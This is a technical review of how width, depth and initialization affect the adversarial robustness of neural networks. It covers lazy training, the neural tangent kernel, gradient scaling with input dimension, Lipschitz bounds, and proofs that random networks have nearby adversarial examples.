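# How width, depth and initialization affect the adversarial robustness of neural networks: the theory and its limits

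## Background: measures of robustness, initialization and lazy training

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause an error. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) took a picture that a network labelled "whale", added a faint pattern to it, and got the label "turtle". They searched for the smallest such pattern for each image on several networks. For GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the pattern's length averaged about 0.2 percent of the image's length, with both taken as vectors of pixel values. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the figure was 20 percent.

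A change of this kind is an adversarial perturbation. How small it can be depends on the data, the training method and choices that an engineer makes before training: the number of units in each layer (the width), the number of layers (the depth) and the size of the random starting weights. Mathematicians have proved many results about the effects of these choices, mostly for random networks or for very wide networks whose weights hardly change in training.

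### A ReLU network and three measures of its sensitivity

Most of the theorems concern the fully connected ReLU network. Its first layer multiplies an input x of d numbers by a matrix of weights and applies the function φ(z) = max(0, z), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, to each resulting number. Every later layer does the same with its own matrix, except the last, which only multiplies. With three layers, the network is f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)). The width m is the number of units in a hidden layer, here the number of entries in φ(W₁ x). The depth L is the number of weight matrices, so a "two-layer" network has one hidden layer. Practical networks usually add a constant, called a bias, to each unit, but the theory often leaves it out. For two classes, one output is enough, and its sign gives the predicted class. For more classes, there are o outputs, and the largest gives the predicted class.

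"Robustness" can refer to several different quantities in this literature, and theorems about one of them do not automatically carry over to another.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, use a measure called perturbation stability. It is the average first-order change in the output, ‖∇f(x)·(x̂ − x)‖, when an input x is moved to a point x̂ drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ε around it. The average is over the inputs, the draws and the random initial weights. The measure therefore captures sensitivity to random noise, not to perturbations chosen by an attacker. Despite the name, a larger value means a less robust network.

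The adversarial distance at an input x is the length of the smallest perturbation r for which the network's decisions at x and x + r differ. It is defined separately for each input and assumes an adversary who chooses the worst direction.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Flipping the sign of f(x) requires changing the output by at least |f(x)|, so the adversarial distance is at least |f(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant. But a large constant doesn't imply that typical inputs are vulnerable, because a single steep spot far from any real data is enough to make it large. Zhu and colleagues prefer an average for this reason.

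A perturbation chosen to change the output can have a much larger effect than a random one of the same length. If we treat f as linear near x, with slope g = ∇f(x) (the input gradient), a perturbation of length ε along g changes the output by ε‖g‖. A random one changes it by about 0.8 ε‖g‖/√d on average, because a random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with d = 3,072, the chosen perturbation is about seventy times as effective. Perturbation stability still depends on ‖g‖, so it is informative about slope at a fixed d, but it leaves out the size of f(x), which is how far the output has to move before the decision flips.

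### The first-order estimate of adversarial distance

Both ingredients appear in a short calculation. To first order, f(x + r) = f(x) + g·r. The decision flips once g·r reaches −f(x). Since |g·r| is at most ‖g‖‖r‖, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖g‖ can do it, and r = −f(x) g/‖g‖² has exactly that length and does reach zero. Hence

adversarial distance ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

With several classes, the numerator becomes the difference between the outputs for the predicted class and a rival class, and the denominator becomes the norm of the difference between those outputs' gradients, as in a lemma of *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018). The estimate is the smallest of these ratios over all rival classes.

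The formula is exact for a linear classifier. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the formula is also exact there as long as no unit switches on or off within the estimated distance of x. Otherwise it can overestimate or underestimate the distance. The *DeepFool* algorithm handles this by repeating the first-order step, recomputing the gradient at each new point, until the label changes. The resulting perturbation changes the label, so its length is an upper bound on the true distance, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the procedure is greedy and may not find the shortest such perturbation.

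These lengths are Euclidean. Many attacks on images instead cap the change to each pixel, and then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries replaces its Euclidean length in the denominator. The same rule holds for the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, to first order, the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the matching ("dual") norm of the loss's input gradient.

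If a network has no biases, its output within each linear piece is ∇f(x)·x, with no constant term. The first-order distance is therefore ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. This distance never exceeds ‖x‖, and it is tiny when the input and gradient are nearly perpendicular, as they typically are in wide random networks.

### Why the size of the weights does not settle the matter

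Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c. So multiplying every weight matrix in a bias-free ReLU network of depth L by c multiplies both the output f(x) and the input gradient ∇f(x) by cᴸ. For example, doubling all the weights of a five-layer network makes both 32 times as large. The sign of the output stays the same at every input, so the network's decisions and adversarial distances do not change. The factor cᴸ also cancels in the first-order formula.

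Perturbation stability and the Lipschitz constant both depend on the scale of the network's output. In the example, both increase 32-fold even though the network is exactly as hard to attack as before. We can therefore draw conclusions about adversarial distance from a gradient bound only if we also know the typical size of f(x).

Initialization is the choice of random starting weights. Three schemes recur in the robustness literature, all with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero. The table lists their variances, as given by Zhu and colleagues.

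| Scheme | First layer | Hidden layers | Last layer | Output, relative to He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/d | 1/m | 1/m | 2^(−L/2) |
| He | 2/d | 2/m | 2/m | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu | 2/m | 2/m | 1/o | √(d/(2o)) |

A ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero and so halves the mean squared signal. The factor of 2 in He initialization makes up for that loss; with LeCun initialization, the signal shrinks with depth. The Allen-Zhu scheme, from *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018), scales the hidden layers as in He initialization but scales the first and last layers differently. Some robustness papers call it "NTK initialization", which is confusing because the paper that introduced the neural tangent kernel used another scaling, equivalent at initialization to LeCun's.

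The last column of the table follows from the scaling argument. Multiplying one draw of standard Gaussian numbers by each scheme's standard deviations gives three networks that are positive multiples of one another. Before training, bias-free networks of the same width and depth therefore have the same distribution of adversarial distances under all three schemes, however much their gradients differ. Initialization can affect the final classifier's adversarial distance only through training.

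### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

The standard theory follows training through a second linear approximation, this time in the weights instead of the input. Collect all the weights in one vector θ with starting value θ₀, and let J(x) be the vector of derivatives of f(x) with respect to the weights, at θ₀. Then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ but a complicated function of x. Training is lazy when this approximation stays accurate throughout training, which typically means the weights move very little relative to their initial size.

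Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ over n training examples, and gradient descent takes very small steps. The weights then move in the direction −Σ eᵢ J(xᵢ), and the output at any input x changes at the rate −Σ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ, where

K(x, x′) = J(x)·J(x′).

This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how far a training step on x′ shifts the output at x. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K stops depending on the random draw of the starting weights and stays constant during training. The limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. In a finite network, the same quantity computed from the current weights is called the empirical NTK, and it can change during training.

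With K constant, the errors obey a linear differential equation. They shrink to zero exponentially if the n × n matrix M of kernel values between training inputs has only positive eigenvalues, and the smallest eigenvalue sets the slowest rate. Trained to the end, the network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)·M⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the random starting network, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and y − f₀(X) lists the labels minus the starting outputs. Training has added a correction to the random network without removing it. Any fragility of the start can therefore survive, unless the correction cancels or outweighs it.

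What makes training lazy is a matter of scale, and width is one route to it among others. For the squared loss, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a sufficient condition: the quantity

κ = (distance from starting outputs to targets) × (curvature in the weights) / (slope in the weights)²

should be much smaller than 1. The network can then reach its targets before its slope has changed noticeably. Three cases follow.

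- **Output scale.** Multiplying the output by α multiplies slope and curvature alike by α, so κ falls as 1/α, provided the starting output stays bounded. A common way to ensure this is to pair each hidden unit with a copy of opposite output sign, so that the network starts at exactly zero.
- **Weight scale.** In a bias-free ReLU network of depth L, multiplying all weights by λ is the same as multiplying the output by λᴸ. Large starting weights therefore also lead to lazy training, under the same proviso.
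- **Width.** For a two-layer network whose output is α(m) times a sum over m units, κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m α(m)). With α(m) = 1/√m this vanishes as the width grows. With α(m) = 1/m the second term does not shrink, and the argument for laziness fails.

The constant does not change adversarial distance at initialization, but it can determine what kind of training follows and therefore the adversarial distance of the trained network.

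Rigorous proofs of lazy training assume enormous widths. Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed that a deep ReLU network matches its tangent kernel at a finite width that is polynomial in the depth, the number of examples and the inverse of the smallest gap between two training inputs, but they acknowledge that the polynomials are large. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Hao Zhu, 2026) gives explicit widths for two-layer networks, using a machine-checked theorem that covers smooth activations such as tanh but not ReLU. Each unit moves by an amount that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the width, and the theorem applies from widths of about 10¹⁵ for 16 training examples and 10¹⁶ for 32. These are sufficient conditions, and experiments show lazy training at far smaller widths. In two-layer ReLU networks with He initialization, Zhu and colleagues found small relative weight changes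 that shrank further as they widened the network.

Whether a network stays in the lazy regime also depends on the loss function. Most classifiers minimize cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the outputs grow. With ordinary all-or-nothing labels, training therefore pushes the outputs towards infinity, and a network of any fixed width eventually leaves the lazy regime. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that training stays lazy if it penalizes movement away from the starting weights or uses labels that give every class positive probability. The error of the linear approximation is then about 1/√m for a network of width m, up to logarithmic factors. Much of the robustness theory assumes squared loss, which avoids the problem.

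### Feature learning

The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, in which the hidden layers change substantially and the linear approximation fails. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce a small experiment that shows the difference. A two-layer network with 200 hidden units is trained to match the outputs of another with three. When the output multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the target network's three weight directions. When it is 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move. In very wide networks, scaling the final layer by 1/m instead of 1/√m has the same effect as the small multiplier, so infinite width alone does not rule out feature learning.

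Networks trained in the lazy regime have been less accurate than those trained ordinarily. Chizat and colleagues forced two widened image networks into the lazy regime on CIFAR-10 and got test accuracies of 61.7 and 56.7 percent, compared with 89.7 and 91.0 percent for the same architectures under ordinary training. Part of that gap came from a badly conditioned linear problem, and other researchers had reached 77.4 percent with a specially designed linearized network. Still, theorems about lazy training describe less accurate classifiers than the ones people use.

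The regimes are also less distinct than their names suggest. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found that in wide networks under the standard scaling, each hidden unit's activation barely changes, but the combined change across the layer does not vanish. This is compatible with a constant kernel, since many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output.

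### Adversarial training, and a conflict over width

Nothing so far has told the network to resist attack. Adversarial training does, by building the attacker into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

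Here S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the sign of the loss's input gradient to increase the loss and moves back into S if the step has left it. To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD usually comes close to the best that gradient-based attacks can do, although a rare, much worse perturbation could still exist. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, is therefore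 an upper limit on accuracy against every perturbation in S. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained reached 46 percent robust accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

They also found that withstanding strong attacks took considerably larger networks than classifying clean images did. The theoretical results are less uniform. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network can fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant only if it has far more parameters than fitting alone requires, which counts in favour of width. The same year, two other groups, Huang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, derived upper bounds on the sensitivity of lazily trained networks, and these bounds grow with width. Bubeck and Sellke's condition is necessary whatever the training method, but meeting it does not guarantee that a wide network is robust. The other results apply to networks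 close to their random initialization, and an upper bound can rise with width while the sensitivity itself stays flat.

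## How initialization sets the size of the input gradient

In a random ReLU network, the average size of the input gradient depends on the variance of the weights and the number of layers. The width cancels out under the standard initialization schemes.

### Following the gradient back through the layers

By the chain rule, the three-layer network f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)) has the input gradient

∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ W₃ᵀ.

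Here D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active at x (its input to the ReLU is positive) and a 0 for each inactive unit. Reading from right to left, we start with the output weights, set the entries of inactive units to zero, multiply by a transposed weight matrix, and repeat the last two steps until we reach the input.

Suppose that the vector g has reached a hidden layer in this way. A random unit is active half the time, so deleting the inactive entries leaves ½‖g‖² of the squared length on average. Multiplying by the transposed weights, which have mean zero and variance σ², then gives a vector with one entry for each incoming unit, and each entry has mean square σ² × ½‖g‖². With m incoming units, a layer therefore multiplies the mean squared length by

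m σ² / 2.

The factor is 1 under He initialization, where σ² = 2/m, and 1/2 under LeCun initialization, where σ² = 1/m. The first layer has d inputs instead of m, but its weight variance is 2/d under He and 1/d under LeCun, so the factors are the same. The recursion starts from the output weights, whose mean squared length is 2 under He and 1 under LeCun. The table gives the results for one output, with lengths for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072).

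| Scheme | Factor per hidden-to-hidden layer | Mean squared gradient length | Root mean square length, L = 5 | Root mean square length, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/2 | 2^(1−L) | 0.25 | 0.0014 |
| He | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Allen-Zhu | 1 | d | 55 | 55 |

At 20 layers, the input gradients under LeCun and Allen-Zhu initialization differ by a factor of about 40,000. The outputs differ by the same factor, so adversarial distances are the same under both.

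The calculation treats the pattern of active units as independent of the weights, but whether a unit is active depends on its incoming weights, which also appear in the gradient. The factor of one half is still exact in an average of squares. Reversing the signs of all the weights into a unit switches it between active and inactive but does not change any product of an even number of those weights, and both sign choices are equally likely. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, used this symmetry to prove that, with weight variance 2 divided by the number of incoming units, the squared derivative of an output with respect to any input coordinate averages exactly 1/d at every width and depth. The figure is 1/d rather than the 2/d that the table implies because Hanin's networks also apply a ReLU to the output. Symmetric random biases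 do not change this average.

### Why more input coordinates help the attacker

Under He initialization, the average length of the input gradient does not depend on the number of input coordinates, d, so the typical size of each gradient coordinate shrinks as 1/√d. The largest first-order effect of a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length therefore does not depend on d either. But an ℓ∞ attack, which caps the change to each coordinate, has a first-order effect proportional to the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. This norm grows as d × 1/√d = √d.

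In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved this for a broad class of networks, including convolutional ones, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. They analyzed paths through the network instead of working layer by layer. A path runs from one input coordinate through a chain of connected units to an output. The derivative of the output with respect to that coordinate is a sum over the paths whose units are all active, and each path contributes the product of its weights.

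Squaring the sum gives one term for each pair of paths. The term for two different paths averages to zero, because where the paths diverge they use two uncorrelated weights with mean zero. The term for a path paired with itself averages to a product of factors, with each unit that has k inputs contributing (2/k) × ½ = 1/k. This product is also the probability of following that path when walking backwards from the output and choosing an incoming connection uniformly at random at each unit. Every such walk ends at an input coordinate, so the contributions of all paths add up to 1, however the units are connected. If the input coordinates play equivalent roles, each one's share is 1/d.

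The proof makes these assumptions:

- Every unit after the input has a ReLU that is active half the time, independently of the weights.
- No path passes through the same layer twice.
- The weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of incoming connections.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and two weights on connections leaving the same unit or input coordinate are uncorrelated.
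- For the result about single coordinates, paths from every input coordinate meet the same collection of unit sizes.

Initialization guarantees the conditions on the weights. Treating the ReLUs as independent is an approximation, but Hanin's symmetry argument makes it unnecessary in fully connected networks. Convolutional networks satisfy the last condition except near the edges of the image. Training breaks the conditions on the weights, so once training begins, the result is a prediction that needs to be tested experimentally.

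The attack acts on the loss, whose gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the outputs. For cross-entropy, the weight on each class's output is the probability that the network gives that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. The gradients of different outputs are uncorrelated, so the mean squares of the weighted terms add. If the network gives ten classes equal probability, each coordinate of the loss gradient has mean square (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/d = 0.9/d. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient therefore grows as √d too, and to first order an ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by an amount proportional to ε√d.

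For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32² = 3,072 coordinates. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, has 150,528, which is 49 times as many. The theory therefore predicts that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is 7 times as large, so an attacker could raise the loss by the same amount with one seventh of the change per pixel.

In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues predicted from a linear model that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the input dimension d. Their estimate did not account for standard initialization, which shrinks the weights as 1/√d.

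The √d law also depends on how the attacker's budget changes with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the change per pixel fixed, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation can grow as √d. They argue that this keeps the ratio between image and perturbation constant, which is a rough measure of what a person would notice. Euclidean attacks follow the √d law under this convention, but not when their Euclidean length is fixed.

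Smaller starting weights would shrink the gradient, but they would also shrink the signal, and deep networks would then fail to train. Average pooling is a more useful way to shrink the gradient. A unit that averages *a* inputs gives each one a fixed weight of 1/*a*, well below the typical random weight of about 1/√*a*, so each pooling layer divides the gradient's length by √*a*. If average pooling alone reduced the image to a single pixel per channel, the gradient's ℓ1 norm would stop growing with *d*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested average pooling on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks of each design. Networks with average pooling were about as accurate as the others and more robust, but the gain was smaller than the theorem implies because training had raised their gradients to about ten times the predicted size.

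### Does the law survive training?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which increased the input dimension d without changing the content. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The largest images have 64 times the dimension of the smallest, so the theory predicts an ℓ1 norm 8 times as large. After standard training, the norm on test images grew in proportion to √d, as predicted. Vulnerability, measured as the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change, rose with it. Accuracy without an attack was the same at every size.

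They then repeated the experiment with adversarial training, using PGD attacks of increasing strength. To first order, such training adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Stronger attacks during training weakened the growth with √d and eventually removed it. Accuracy hardly dropped at first, but began to fall at about the attack strength where the dependence on dimension had nearly disappeared. At any given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four image sizes.

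A rival explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Shafahi and colleagues (2019) showed that robust classification becomes harder in high dimensions if the data are spread evenly, for instance over concentric spheres. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that images are not spread this way, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises.

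The enlarged images support this reply, at least for the extra pixels. A classifier could average each block of copied pixels back into one and then apply the small-image network. Averaging changes of at most ε gives a change of at most ε, so this classifier would be exactly as accurate and robust as the original. The enlarged data therefore don't force vulnerability to grow; standard training fails to find the robust solution. The experiment can't rule out that the data contribute to the vulnerability that already exists at 32 pixels.

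Enlarging images by copying pixels adds no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used about 80,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, in 12 classes, and shrank them to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way, but this time adversarial training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. Higher resolution can therefore help adversarially trained networks, even though it makes normally trained networks more vulnerable.

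Gradients grew with √d only on the test images, where they also increased during training. On the training images, they shrank during training and became independent of dimension, even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training examples, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at random initialization. The measurements fit this idea but do not establish it, because the trained weights may have produced the same scaling for another reason.

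### The steepest slope anywhere

These averages describe the gradient at one fixed input, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slope at any input. A simple upper bound on this constant is the product of the largest factors by which the weight matrices can stretch a vector. A wide square matrix with He weights can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2.8, so for 100 hidden layers the bound exceeds 10⁴⁴. This bound is far too high, because no input direction is stretched by the maximum factor at every layer.

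Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, found the true order of magnitude for wide networks. They study bias-free networks with one output and H = L − 1 hidden layers. The weights have variance 2/m in every layer except the last, where the variance is 1. They call this a variant of He initialization, and for one output it coincides with the Allen-Zhu scheme. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distances lies between two fixed multiples of

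√(d ln(eH)),

where e ≈ 2.718. At a fixed input, the gradient's length is of order √d, as the recursion predicts. The steepest slope therefore exceeds a typical one only by a factor of order √ln(eH). This factor is 1 for one hidden layer and √5.6 ≈ 2.4 for 100, so 99 extra layers raise the estimate by a factor of 2.4. To convert to ordinary He initialization, we divide by √(d/2), which leaves a Lipschitz constant of order √ln(eH) that depends on neither width nor input dimension.

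For ℓ∞ attacks, the same conversion gives a constant of order √(d ln(eH)). The √d law therefore holds at the worst input as well as at a typical one.

The earlier *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) gave matching bounds of order √d for one hidden layer, but its upper bound for deeper networks was looser and grew exponentially with depth.

The proof of the upper bound fixes all the weights except those of the last layer. The slope at an input x in a direction z is then the inner product of the random output weights with a fixed vector v(x, z), the rate at which the last hidden layer changes. Each inner product is Gaussian with bounded variance, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest of them over all x and z on the unit sphere. The largest of M independent standard Gaussians is about √(2 ln M), so we need to know how many of the vectors v(x,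 z) are really different.

Nearby inputs activate mostly the same units and so have nearly the same v. The proof guarantees this for inputs within a distance of roughly 1/H², ignoring logarithms. Covering a sphere in d dimensions with patches of that size takes about H²ᵈ patches, so ln M is of order d ln(eH). Taking the square root gives the bound. Dudley's inequality extends the bound from a finite grid to the whole sphere by adding up contributions from increasingly fine grids.

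The lower bound needs many inputs whose slopes differ. Dirksen and colleagues fix one direction and compare the last hidden layer at two points on either side of x, each at a distance of order 1/H. They show that these differences are well separated for inputs x that lie about 1/H apart. The number of such inputs is exponential in d ln(eH), and Sudakov's inequality, a counterpart to Dudley's, turns that number into a lower bound of the right size. Extra depth thus makes the slope vary over shorter distances, so the maximum is taken over more distinct slopes, but it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

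The October 2026 revision added the depth factor to the lower bound. The previous version had only √d for Euclidean distances. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested the finite-difference approach and drafted a proof, which the mathematicians checked and rewrote.

These results require very wide networks. The matching bounds hold for m ≥ C d H⁶ ln(eH), where C is an unspecified constant. The upper bound alone needs m ≥ C d H⁴ ln²(eH), and the estimate at a fixed input needs only m ≥ C H² ln(eH). The table shows the scale of these conditions for C = 1 and d = 3,072, but the true constants may be much larger.

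| Hidden layers H | Factor √ln(eH) | Width for the fixed-input estimate | Width for the upper bound | Width for matching bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 330 | 3.4 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 2.4 | 56,000 | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

Real networks with one hidden layer can be wide enough to meet the condition, but with 100 hidden layers, even the upper bound would require a single weight matrix to have more than 10²⁵ entries. These widths are sufficient and may not be necessary, but applying the factor of 2.4 to networks of realistic size is an extrapolation.

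The lower bound still holds when the network has biases, whatever their distribution, because far from the origin the network behaves as it would without them. For common symmetric bias distributions, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √(d(H + ln m)). It is not known whether biases actually make the Lipschitz constant grow this much faster with depth.

### Gradients fluctuate more in deep, narrow networks

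The recursion gives the mean squared gradient over all random draws of the weights. In a deep, narrow network, most draws produce a squared gradient far below that mean.

To see why, take a small step at the input and follow it forward through a network with He initialization. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the resulting change by the average of m random terms, one per unit. A term is 0 if the unit is inactive and twice the square of a standard Gaussian number if it is active. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so their average has mean 1 and variance 5/m. The factors from successive layers multiply, so their logarithms add. After H layers, the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about

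β = 5H/m

and a mean of about −β/2.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this logarithm is approximately Gaussian, with this mean and variance, when depth and width grow together. If the layers have different widths, 5H/m becomes 5 times the sum of the reciprocals of the widths. The table shows what this implies for the squared length, scaled so that its mean is always 1.

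| Width m | Hidden layers H | β | Median | Middle 68 percent of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.38 to 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.009 to 0.77 |

In the last row, a typical network's squared gradient is about one-twelfth of the mean, because rare initializations with very large gradients raise the mean. Any measure that averages over initializations, such as perturbation stability, can therefore misrepresent a typical network of this shape. If the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, as in the standard tangent-kernel theory, β goes to zero and the fluctuations vanish.

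Because β is the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, a single layer of 10 units adds as much to it as 100 layers of 1,000 units each. Hanin points out that, for a given depth and total number of units, β is smallest when all the layers have the same width. β also predicted early training speed in an experiment that Hanin reproduces, with 100 training runs for each architecture. Fully connected networks with a larger β took longer to reach 20 percent accuracy at classifying handwritten digits.

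These fluctuations do not make a random network easier or harder to attack at a given input. In a bias-free network with Gaussian weights, the sign-reversal symmetry implies that the gradient's direction at a fixed input is uniformly random and independent of its length. The output is the inner product of the gradient and the input, so for a given direction it grows in proportion to the gradient's length. The first-order adversarial distance is the output's magnitude divided by that length, so it depends only on the direction and has the same distribution at every width and depth.

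## Why wide random networks have adversarial examples close to every typical input

The first-order estimate of adversarial distance relies on the input gradient staying constant between the input and the decision boundary. A series of papers from 2020 to 2026 proved that the gradient stays nearly constant in random networks of fixed depth when the layers are wide and the number of input coordinates, d, is large. A change of about 1/√d of the input's length is then enough to flip the decision.

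### A random linear function

The simplest random classifier is the sign of f(x) = w·x, where w is a vector of d independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. The first-order formula is exact here, so the adversarial distance is |w·x|/‖w‖. If each weight has standard deviation σ, then w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖x‖, while ‖w‖ is close to σ√d. Hence

adversarial distance / ‖x‖ ≈ |Z|/√d,

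where Z is a standard Gaussian number. The distance is short because the d terms of w·x have random signs and mostly cancel, whereas an attacker can choose the sign of every change so that all d contributions add up. The table gives the chance that a perturbation of a given length, in the best direction, flips the sign.

| Length relative to the input | At d = 3,072 | Chance of flipping the sign |
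|---|---|---|
| 0.1/√d | 0.18% | 8% |
| 1/√d | 1.8% | 68% |
| 2/√d | 3.6% | 95% |
| 3/√d | 5.4% | 99.7% |

This calculation fixes the input first and then draws the weights. Once the weights are known, some inputs are much safer, such as x = w, which is at distance ‖x‖ from the boundary. Such inputs are rare in any data set collected without looking at the weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gives the general argument. If each input escapes attack with probability at most q, then the share of inputs that escape, averaged over networks, is also at most q. By Markov's inequality, the share exceeds √q in at most a fraction √q of random networks. So when q is small, most random networks are vulnerable at most inputs, whatever the distribution of the data.

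### Why two-layer networks are almost linear

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the linear calculation to the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

which has m hidden units. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each wᵢ is a vector of Gaussian weights with variance 1/d. The input has length √d, so its coordinates are of size about 1 and each wᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian number. Relative to this input, a perturbation of length 1 has size 1/√d. For a smooth activation φ, the argument has three steps.

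1. **The output has constant size.** The m terms have random signs, so their sum grows as √m, and the factor 1/√m cancels this growth. The mean square of f(x) is the average of φ(Z)².
2. **The gradient has constant size.** The gradient is (1/√m) Σ aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ, and each wᵢ has length close to 1. The same cancellation gives a mean squared length equal to the average of φ′(Z)².
3. **The gradient changes slowly.** The second derivative of f in a fixed direction u is (1/√m) Σ aᵢ φ″(wᵢ·x)(wᵢ·u)². Each (wᵢ·u)² is about 1/d, so this sum is about 1/d too. In the worst direction it is larger by a factor of about √d, because there are exponentially many distinct directions in d dimensions. The curvature is therefore at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms, and a move of length R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d.

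The first two steps show that a linear function with this value and gradient would change sign within a constant distance. The third shows that the network is nearly linear over any distance much smaller than √d, which is far more than the attack requires. If the input moves in a straight line in the gradient's direction and the gradient never changes by more than a tenth of its length, the output changes by 90 to 110 percent of the linear prediction. A single step slightly longer than the first-order distance therefore flips the sign, which completes the proof.

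ReLU networks need a different third step, because a ReLU has no second derivative at zero. Their gradient changes only when units switch on or off. A perturbation δ can switch unit i only if |wᵢ·δ| is at least |wᵢ·x|. Typically |wᵢ·δ| is about ‖δ‖/√d and |wᵢ·x| is about 1, so few units switch. For d = 3,072 and a perturbation of length 1 at right angles to x, chosen without reference to the weights, about 0.6 percent of units switch.

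The attacker does look at the weights, however, so the proof must rule out a direction in which many more units switch. Bubeck and colleagues check a fine grid of perturbations and then bound what can happen between grid points. This method limits the width on both sides:

- **Lower limit.** Up to 4d units can switch between a grid point and its surroundings. Together they can change the gradient by about √(d/m), ignoring logarithms, which is small only if m is much larger than d. The theorem requires a width of at least C d ln²d, where C is an unspecified constant.
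- **Upper limit.** Wider networks need a finer grid, and the chance of a failure somewhere on the grid then increases. The theorem allows widths up to about exp(d^0.24), and Bubeck and colleagues note that any exponent below 1/2 is possible.

For smooth activations, the result holds for any width that is less than exponential in d and at least a constant that depends on the allowed probability of failure.

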